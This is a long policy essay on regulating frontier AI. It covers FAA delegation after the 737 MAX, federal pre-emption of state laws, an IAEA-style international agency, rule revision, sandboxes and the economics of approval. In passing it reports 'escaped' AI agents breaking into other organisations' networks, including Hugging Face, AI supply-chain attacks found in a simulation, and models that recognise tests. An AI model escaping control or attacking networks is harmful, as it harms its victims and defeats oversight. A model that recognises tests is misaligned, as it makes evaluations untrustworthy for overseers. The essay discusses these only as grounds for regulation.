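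The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX shows how an agency can lose its independence without anyone intending it. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because it can't hire enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. Boeing paid the salaries of about 1,500 employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

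Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new system called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it acted only on readings of both the angle of the wings to the oncoming air and the G-force on the aircraft. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, and dropped the G-force condition, so a reading from a single angle sensor could trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

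A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached different parts of the FAA in fragments. The FAA had not understood the system well enough to judge for itself whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee went further in September 2020 and blamed regulatory capture. Its report found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did FAA work perceived potential undue pressure. But a committee chosen by the transport secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound but needed improvement. Congress kept delegation, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do its work and made it illegal for their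 managers to interfere with that work.

An AI agency would face the same shortage of specialists and would be tempted to rely on tests by companies or private verifiers. The 737 MAX case suggests that this would be safe only if the agency had enough of its own testers to repeat some of the tests and notice late changes. A small change to a model's tools or permissions could matter as much as the change to the plane's MCAS flight-control software.

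The agency would also need rules about its staff's past and future employers. It could bar all staff from cases involving a recent employer, and make them wait before joining a company they have overseen. This would be fairer than removing a director because he once worked for an unpopular company, which doesn't protect independence.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

Congress must also decide how far federal law should override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal "ceiling" stops states from setting stricter rules, whereas a "floor" sets a minimum that they may exceed. American law uses both. States can't set their own safety standards for aircraft design, but the Clean Air Act has long allowed California to seek permission for stricter car emission rules.

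The best argument for a ceiling is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Fifty regulators would compete for the same few specialists, and most would lack security clearances. A company might also have to prepare several versions of the same report because states define incidents or risks differently. The FRONTIER Act's July text would therefore set a ceiling for the duties it covers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would preserve general laws, protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, and states' control over their own purchases.

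Different rules don't always conflict. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, if the incident counts under both laws.

CSIS argues that states are useful test beds for a future federal law. For example, Congress could learn from the compulsory audits due to start in Illinois in 2028 before imposing similar ones nationwide. A federal ceiling on state rules in 2027 could end the experiment before it produced any results.

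The quality of the federal office matters even more. If Congress overrode the state laws and left the new office with a budget like CAISI's, developers would escape the states' rules without facing a federal regulator that could enforce its own. A federal floor is safer until the office has shown that it can do the job, after which the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

Under the July text, state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal duties in court, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This would partly guard against federal inaction, but the attorneys general could not write rules or issue emergency orders.

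The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. Its December 2025 order outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, in addition to the task force that challenges those laws in court. These measures may discourage states from passing AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome.

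### An atomic energy agency for AI

A national regulator can't inspect a laboratory in another country. Haydn Belfield's paper proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to share the benefits of AI research and check that countries follow common safeguards. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, begin with joint evaluations of models, and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres.

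Belfield would use access to chips to encourage countries to join. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose regulation met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Having so few companies would make the rule easier to enforce, but a country would have less reason to join if it could make good chips itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy under licence while it built its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind.

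The IAEA, founded in 1957, has about 2,500 staff. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material at declared sites, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the agency developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't force its way into a site or punish a country. If it finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA also publishes reactor safety standards and sends review teams, but national regulators license the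 reactors.

An AI agency of this kind would therefore be better suited to monitoring large training runs than to approving releases. Even monitoring would be harder in some ways than tracking uranium, which inspectors can weigh. A country could copy a model's weights onto a few drives, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot. Belfield's plan also assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find.

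### The US–China dialogue

No such agency is close to existing. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The closest the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have come to joint oversight is a new dialogue between their governments.

The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September 2026 as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it and agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents (Taiwanese newspaper UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Bessent also wanted to share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The White House announced the dialogue later that month and said it would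 meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides later set the next round for 27 November.

Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a trade dispute could interrupt it. Three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but the meeting went ahead.

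Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is much vaguer. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the meeting, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

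The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Officials on both sides would first have to know which incidents to report and whom to call. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

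## Revising the rules from what is learned

Any institution that oversees frontier AI will begin with rules that are partly wrong, because lawmakers have to guess how models will behave and how companies will respond. A regulator corrects a rule by collecting data, comparing it with the assumptions behind the rule, changing the rule, and checking whether the change helped.

Suppose a regulator requires new hacking tests whenever a developer adds more than 10 percent to a model's training compute, on the assumption that smaller updates make little difference. In the first year developers report 40 smaller updates. Through spot checks, the regulator finds that six of them made the model much better at hacking, each time because the developer had added a new tool. The regulator extends the rule to new tools. A year later it checks how many dangerous updates still escape testing and how many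 of the extra tests found nothing, because otherwise it wouldn't know whether the change had fixed the problem or only added work.

### Where the loop breaks

A regulator can collect data and never analyse them properly. General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 an official at the American road safety agency proposed an investigation, but the agency decided against it. The company did not begin its recall until 2014. Its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the switch. A government audit in 2015 found that the agency had not thoroughly reviewed the safety data it received.

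Even after a good analysis, a correction may come too late. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the plane. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Regulators may also see the problem in time but lack the power to fix it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who found dangerous models below the compute threshold would have to wait for Congress to lower it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the votes this takes. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate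 and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 250.

### Rulemaking by an agency

Congress can avoid some of these votes by letting an agency fill in the details. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, all after public comment. One sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, another covers the licensing of private verifiers, and the third defines which changes to a model or a framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

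The deadline looks optimistic. The ordinary steps that Mark and Scher describe add up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. An office that doesn't yet exist would have to complete this process for three rules at once while hiring its staff. Agencies often miss such deadlines. Three years after the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, regulators had missed about 62 percent of the 279 rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

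The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds by rule but not lower them. The European Commission can move the EU AI Act's compute threshold in either direction, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. Elected politicians therefore keep control without having to pass a new law for each change.

### Reviews on a fixed date

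A scheduled review forces officials to look at a law even when nothing has gone wrong. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

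The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In the final version, the legislature replaced that power with the recommendations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

The review's narrow scope is a bigger problem than its lack of force. The incidents of 2026 showed a weakness in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition is not among the three on the department's list for review. A review limited to questions chosen in advance can easily miss what was learned during the year.

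The EU's reviews are broader but slower. *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on matters such as whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works. A full evaluation of the Act is due by 2 August 2029. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU, monitoring and revision apply even before the high-risk rules take effect.

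The annual assessment can therefore reveal a new danger early, but it can't yet measure how well the high-risk rules work. Under the postponed timetable, those rules will have applied to recruitment software for only eight months when the 2028 report is due. They will start applying to AI in products such as medical devices on the day the report is due.

### Laws that expire

Lawmakers can force a decision on whether to renew a law by giving it an end date. The June 2026 House draft combined transparency and audit duties for large developers with a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Both would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies would have wanted to keep the freeze and supporters of regulation would have wanted to keep the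 duties, so each side would have lost something in a deadlock. Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no expiry date.

American drug regulation offers a successful example of regular revision. Since 1992, Congress has allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees for reviewing their products, but only for five years at a time. At each renewal, Congress has revised the programme, including the targets for how quickly the agency must review applications. One reason this works is that the FDA depends on the fees, so everyone involved has a strong reason to renew the law. A drawback is that the agency negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress votes.

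An expiry date can also end a law for reasons unrelated to how well it works. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to agree on government funding. Congress revived it about six weeks later in a spending bill. If an AI incident law lapsed the same way, regulators would lose reports during the gap, and companies would not know whether their reporting duties would return.

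### What sandboxes have taught regulators

In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out new products under supervision, often with some temporary relief from the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one in 2016. In its first year it accepted 50 of 146 applications, mostly from start-ups. The authority learned that some of these firms couldn't launch because banks refused to open accounts for them. It would have been unlikely to discover this by reviewing its own rules, since they weren't the obstacle.

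Most of the statistical evidence concerns benefits to companies. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the British sandbox than comparable firms that had not yet entered, which suggests that investors valued admission. The finding doesn't show whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

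From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to test a faster route for medical software. The agency would first assess how a company develops software, then require less review of each product. It concluded that it couldn't put this approach into practice under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation.

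Utah's legislature drew on lessons from the state's AI policy office. The office, set up in 2024, can offer companies temporary relief from penalties while it studies their products. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. The law passed only a few months after the agreement, so it probably drew more on the office's wider study of mental health than on results from ElizaChat's trial.

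The EU AI Act requires national authorities that run AI sandboxes to report every year on incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, to recommend changes to the Act. These reports will probably help most with ordinary problems, such as how a small company can document its training data.

None of these sandboxes tested a frontier model for catastrophic risk, and the method is poorly suited to doing so. A few months of supervised use can reveal confusing instructions or a common error, but not a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Participation is also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide tend to stay out.

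### Comparing the speeds

In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured in human working time, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(5.9/4.2), or roughly 2.65, during a 180-day (about 5.9-month) rulemaking.

UK AISI estimated the doubling time for its own set of hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The table applies all three doubling times to the periods in the laws and bills.

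| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days (FRONTIER Act rulemaking) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.65 times |
| 1 year (California's review of definitions) | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 7.2 times |
| 2 years (FRONTIER Act review of thresholds) | 8 times | 34 times | 53 times |
| 3 years (expiry in the June draft) | 23 times | 202 times | 380 times |

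These figures extrapolate past trends and are not forecasts. At the fastest rate, a model that can handle one-hour tasks today would handle 380-hour tasks, or more than nine weeks of work, in three years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The danger of a task also does not rise in proportion to its length.

The comparison still suggests that a 180-day rulemaking could keep up reasonably well if officials met the deadline, while a three-year wait could leave in place a law written for very different systems. But a fixed timetable can become outdated too. UK AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell by about 40 percent in three months, and two models it tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. The institute doesn't know whether these results mark the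 start of a faster trend.

### California's first year with SB 53

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 was meant to ease it by making companies disclose evidence that could inform later laws. Companies choose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims.

The report calls the law a critical first step but says California should prepare for recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors). It also warns that early decisions, such as how detailed safety frameworks must be and which incident reports officials examine first, will shape the state's approach for years. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues that first proposed this approach for California, so the assessment is sympathetic rather than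 independent.

The evidence that exposed SB 53's main weakness came from the companies and victims that told the public about the attacks by escaped agents, not from the law's own reporting system. SB 53 probably didn't require a report on any of those attacks. In August OpenAI, which had opposed California's stricter bill of 2024, asked the state to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

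Governor Newsom justified the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) by citing the hacking incidents and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, along with calls from the public and company leaders for stricter rules. The order gave officials 59 days to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers the recent cases.

California officials released their recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four experts. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. After each such order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate,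 identify lessons and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Few other proposals so explicitly require officials to learn from each use of an emergency power.

Evidence supports some of these changes much better than others. The case for a wider definition of incidents is strong because known events fell outside the old one. The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), rests on a prediction. It can still be reasonable, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that good policy should use modelling and historical comparison as well as observed harm. But experience with SB 53 can't show where the cap should be.

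Political pressure explains the speed better than the evidence does. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, presented the recommendations as a contrast with President Trump. The experts also brought earlier views. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed licensed private regulators in 2023, and the recommendations include licensed private verifiers.

The law hasn't changed yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.2 months, it would grow about 18-fold in that time. The legislature could avoid most of this delay by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately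 but needs a two-thirds vote.

### Europe's postponement

European lawmakers had to revise the AI Act before they had finished it. The first draft, from April 2021, contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and after ChatGPT's launch they "scrambled to modify" it, as CSIS puts it. By contrast, when the high-risk duties were postponed in 2026, nobody had data on whether they protected people or what they cost in practice, because they had never applied.

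There was good evidence that the start date was unrealistic. The Act relies on technical standards for the details of how companies should meet its general requirements, and the European standards bodies were well behind schedule in writing them. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several countries were late in appointing regulators. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 without knowing exactly what they had to do.

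In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled one out that month, then proposed a postponement in November. The standards were already late in July, so their lateness alone doesn't explain the change of position. The evidence justified some delay, and pressure from companies probably affected when the Commission admitted it.

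The Commission proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The start would then have depended on evidence that companies could follow the rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could cause the same problem if the standards are late again.

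The amendment was signed on 8 July 2026, 25 days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work they didn't yet need. If companies conclude that deadlines will move, fewer will prepare for the next one.

### What to fix and what to leave open

Companies have good reasons to want stable rules. They build reporting systems, train staff and sign contracts based on current law, and frequent changes are hardest on companies with few lawyers. Frequent changes also make it harder for regulators to learn, because they can't compare incident figures from one year to the next if the definition of an incident has changed.

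One response is to write laws that contain little that could become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that disclosure leaves more room for experimentation than technical requirements or approval before release. But SB 53 is a disclosure law, and its definition of an incident proved too narrow within seven months of the law taking effect. The main advantage of disclosure rules is that they are easy to correct, because a company that has to report more kinds of incident can usually do so without redesigning its model.

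Lawmakers could put the basic duties in a statute and let the regulator change definitions and thresholds after, say, 90 days' notice. They could also specify in advance what would trigger a change. For example, a law could lower its compute threshold automatically if independent testers found that two models below it had passed a set level on a test of hacking ability. This would work like the plans that let medical software companies make changes the FDA has already authorised. Companies would know what to expect, and the regulator wouldn't need a new vote in the legislature. The trigger would still depend on someone testing models that the law doesn't yet cover, so the regulator would need the money and access to do that.

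## What approval costs and what it prevents

A regulator revising its rules needs to know whether they are too strict or too lenient. An agency that decides on releases can err by approving a harmful system or by delaying or refusing a safe one. The first error hurts people whom a refusal would have protected. The second deprives would-be users of benefits, such as a hospital that could have used the model to find security flaws in its software before criminals did.

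Approving a harmful product usually gets more attention than delaying a useful one, because people injured by a product can testify before Congress, while those a delayed product would have helped seldom know it. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Companies have the opposite bias, because they earn money from a release and pay for only part of the harm it causes.

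If an agency raises the pass mark of its test, it will approve fewer unsafe models but reject more safe ones. Lowering the pass mark has the opposite effect. A better test can reduce both kinds of error, but it usually takes longer, which delays every safe model.

### A worked example

Suppose a safe model brings society 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months, until a newer model replaces it. A harmful model brings no benefit and does 1,000 units of damage. One model in 100 is harmful, and nobody can tell which without a test. These figures are illustrative.

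If the government lets companies release every model at once, the average value of a model is

0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.88

Now suppose the government requires a one-month test that catches 80 percent of harmful models and wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe ones. A safe model that passes has 11 months of use left, and a fifth of the harmful models still get through:

0.99 × 0.95 × 11 − 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 8.35

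A three-month test that catches 90 percent of harmful models, with the same rate of wrong rejections, is worth less than the shorter one:

0.99 × 0.95 × 9 − 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 7.46

The two extra months prevent 1 unit of expected damage but lose about 1.9 units of benefit. The agency could instead keep the one-month test and raise the pass mark. If it then caught 90 percent of harmful models but rejected 25 percent of safe ones, the value would fall to 7.17, so this change would also be a net loss.

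The table adds two variations. In the first, 0.1 percent of models are harmful instead of 1 percent. In the second, the share is still 1 percent, but the developer withdraws a harmful model fast enough to reduce the damage by three quarters.

| Policy | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful | 1% harmful, fast withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.88 | 10.99 | 9.38 |
| One-month test | 8.35 | 10.24 | 9.85 |
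| Three-month test | 7.46 | 8.44 | 8.21 |

If only one model in 1,000 is harmful, immediate release is best, because a one-month test delays 999 safe models to look for the harmful one. The test is worthwhile only if more than about 0.19 percent of models are harmful, or roughly one in 500. Fast withdrawal raises that threshold to about 0.77 percent, or one in 130. If 1 percent of models are harmful, fast withdrawal reduces the advantage of testing from 6.47 units to 0.47, so it nearly replaces approval. The fast-withdrawal column applies only to models that a developer can withdraw, which excludes open-weight models.

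Nobody knows what share of frontier models would cause a catastrophe. Two people who estimate it at one in 100 and one in 1,000 will disagree about approval even if they agree on everything else, and no evidence available today can settle which estimate is right.

In the 1 percent case without fast withdrawal, a one-month test would be worth having even if it caught only one harmful model in six. So the finding that models can recognise tests isn't enough on its own to reject testing. But the calculation assumes that passing the test has no other effects. If a developer loosened its safeguards because its model had passed, a weak test could do more harm than no test.

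### Approval, withdrawal and liability in one model

In the example, the agency tests once and then stops learning. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a case where evidence arrives both before and after release. A company pays to test a product that is either good or bad for society, and everyone sees the results and updates the probability that it is good. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm as long as it stays on sale.

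The best policy for society has three cut-offs for the probability that a product is good. The company should give up on the product if the probability falls to the lowest cut-off and release it if the probability rises to the highest. After release, the company should withdraw the product if the probability falls to the middle one. With illustrative cut-offs of 20, 40 and 80 percent, a product with a 60 percent chance of being good needs more testing if it isn't yet on sale, but should stay on sale if it already is.

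Without government intervention, the company in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one. The government can change this by requiring approval, ordering withdrawal, or making the company pay for harm (liability).

The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If others benefit little, the agency should set approval and withdrawal at the ideal levels and use liability to discourage companies from testing too many doubtful products. If others benefit a lot, companies develop too few products, so the government should drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient. Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in American law, which relies on liability for ordinary consumer goods, where benefits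 to others are small, and on clinical trials for medicines, where they are large.

Frontier AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, which in this model would favour lenient approval. But the model assumes that developers publish all their test results, and AI companies don't. Its main version also assumes that harm builds up steadily and ends when the product leaves the market, whereas a single catastrophe would do most of its damage before anyone could withdraw the product.

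*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models cases where evidence of harm appears only after a company has gone ahead, and undoing the decision is costly. The paper shows when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. Such a promise gives the company certainty but prevents the regulator from acting on anything it learns later. That would be a serious drawback when regulating an AI model that its developer keeps changing.

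### Whether to adopt a risky technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In the model, the new technology's productivity grows faster than that of the technology it replaces, but it may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

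A sector should switch to the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss after a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss covers all later years.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, so the yearly risk of being stuck with a disastrous technology starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers μ to

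0.2e^(−1) ÷ (0.2e^(−1) + 0.8) ≈ 0.084

and the yearly risk to about 0.2 percent. They let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, a sector in the middle of that range should switch after about 35 quiet years, and the whole economy after about 40.

If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption if damages are large, because a more powerful technology also does more damage, and a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth justifies faster adoption, although it should still be gradual.

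Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are very uncertain, so these figures are not a timetable for AI. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their policy advice also distinguishes between sectors, because some are riskier than others. They show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better safety record. The EU's list of high-risk uses is closer to this approach than a single decision on whether to release a frontier model.

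The crucial assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. His assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later. Both assumptions are partly right. The public learned from real attacks what escaped agents could do, but UK AISI discovered Astra's supply-chain attacks in a simulation before release.

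In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They assume that a company knows at least as much as the regulator, cares too little about harm or gains too much from success, and can't undo an expansion. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

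For a frontier model, such a cap might allow 10,000 users in the first month and a million in the second if nothing had gone wrong. The staged release of GPT-5.6 looked a little like this, except that outsiders didn't know what evidence would end it. A cap also avoids the all-or-nothing choice in the worked example. But it limits only the number of users, so it gives little protection if a single early user could cause the catastrophe.

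### What happened to American drugs after 1962

The best-known success of drug approval is that it kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States. Doctors in many countries gave the sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence instead of approving the drug. Officials there counted 17 affected births, some linked to samples the company had given to doctors.

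Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide under the 1938 US drug law. The scandal then prompted the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness. Any estimate of what the 1962 law achieved therefore has to leave out thalidomide, although supporters of approval often cite the case.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the costs in 1973. He used the years before the law to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without it, much as before. The actual number fell to about 16. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

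Peltzman's method counts the effects of everything else that changed in the same years as effects of the law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had made them more careful. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas dealt with this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is still a large loss but much smaller than the sixfold fall.

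Counting the drugs that never reached the market also overstates what patients lost if some of those drugs didn't work. The 1962 law made the FDA check whether the medicines it had approved since 1938 worked, and the agency eventually judged about 30 percent of some 3,400 products ineffective.

Regulators also still delay safe products. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting of AI, gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

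### What happened to medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as heart valves, usually need clinical evidence before approval. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is similar to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review.

In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern examined medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the second. In an early version of the study, Stern estimated that such a delay could cost about 8 percent of a product's lifetime revenue.

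The delay came much more from unclear procedures than from the novelty of the technology, which had little effect. Once companies knew what an application should contain, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent. Small firms were also less likely to be first with a new kind of device. An AI agency could therefore probably save a lot of time by publishing its requirements, without weakening them. The August 2026 framework was kept secret.

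*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) used agency records linked to patents and insurance claims to compare established types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with others that it did not. The relaxed rules led to more and better new technology, particularly from small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability.

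Some of these effects are very large, partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* lists results from an earlier version of the study for devices that moved from Class III to Class II. Patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Prices changed little for this group, and the results on adverse events were mixed and somewhat noisy. A study that finds no increase in such data could still have missed a rare but serious new danger.

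In a research brief on a 2023 version, Rogers estimated that strict rules for current Class II devices could be costing up to $55 billion a year in lost benefits. The estimate assumes that deregulation would have the same effect on these devices as on those the FDA has already deregulated. The agency probably relaxed the rules first where it expected the least trouble, so the true figure could well be lower.

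The study is good evidence against keeping strict approval for products that regulators understand well, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Rogers calls regulation before sale "compelling for high-risk, radical technologies" and says its benefit is less clear for established or low-risk ones. An AI agency could apply his finding by dropping full reviews for kinds of updates that had repeatedly proved harmless.

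### The objection that approval is too slow

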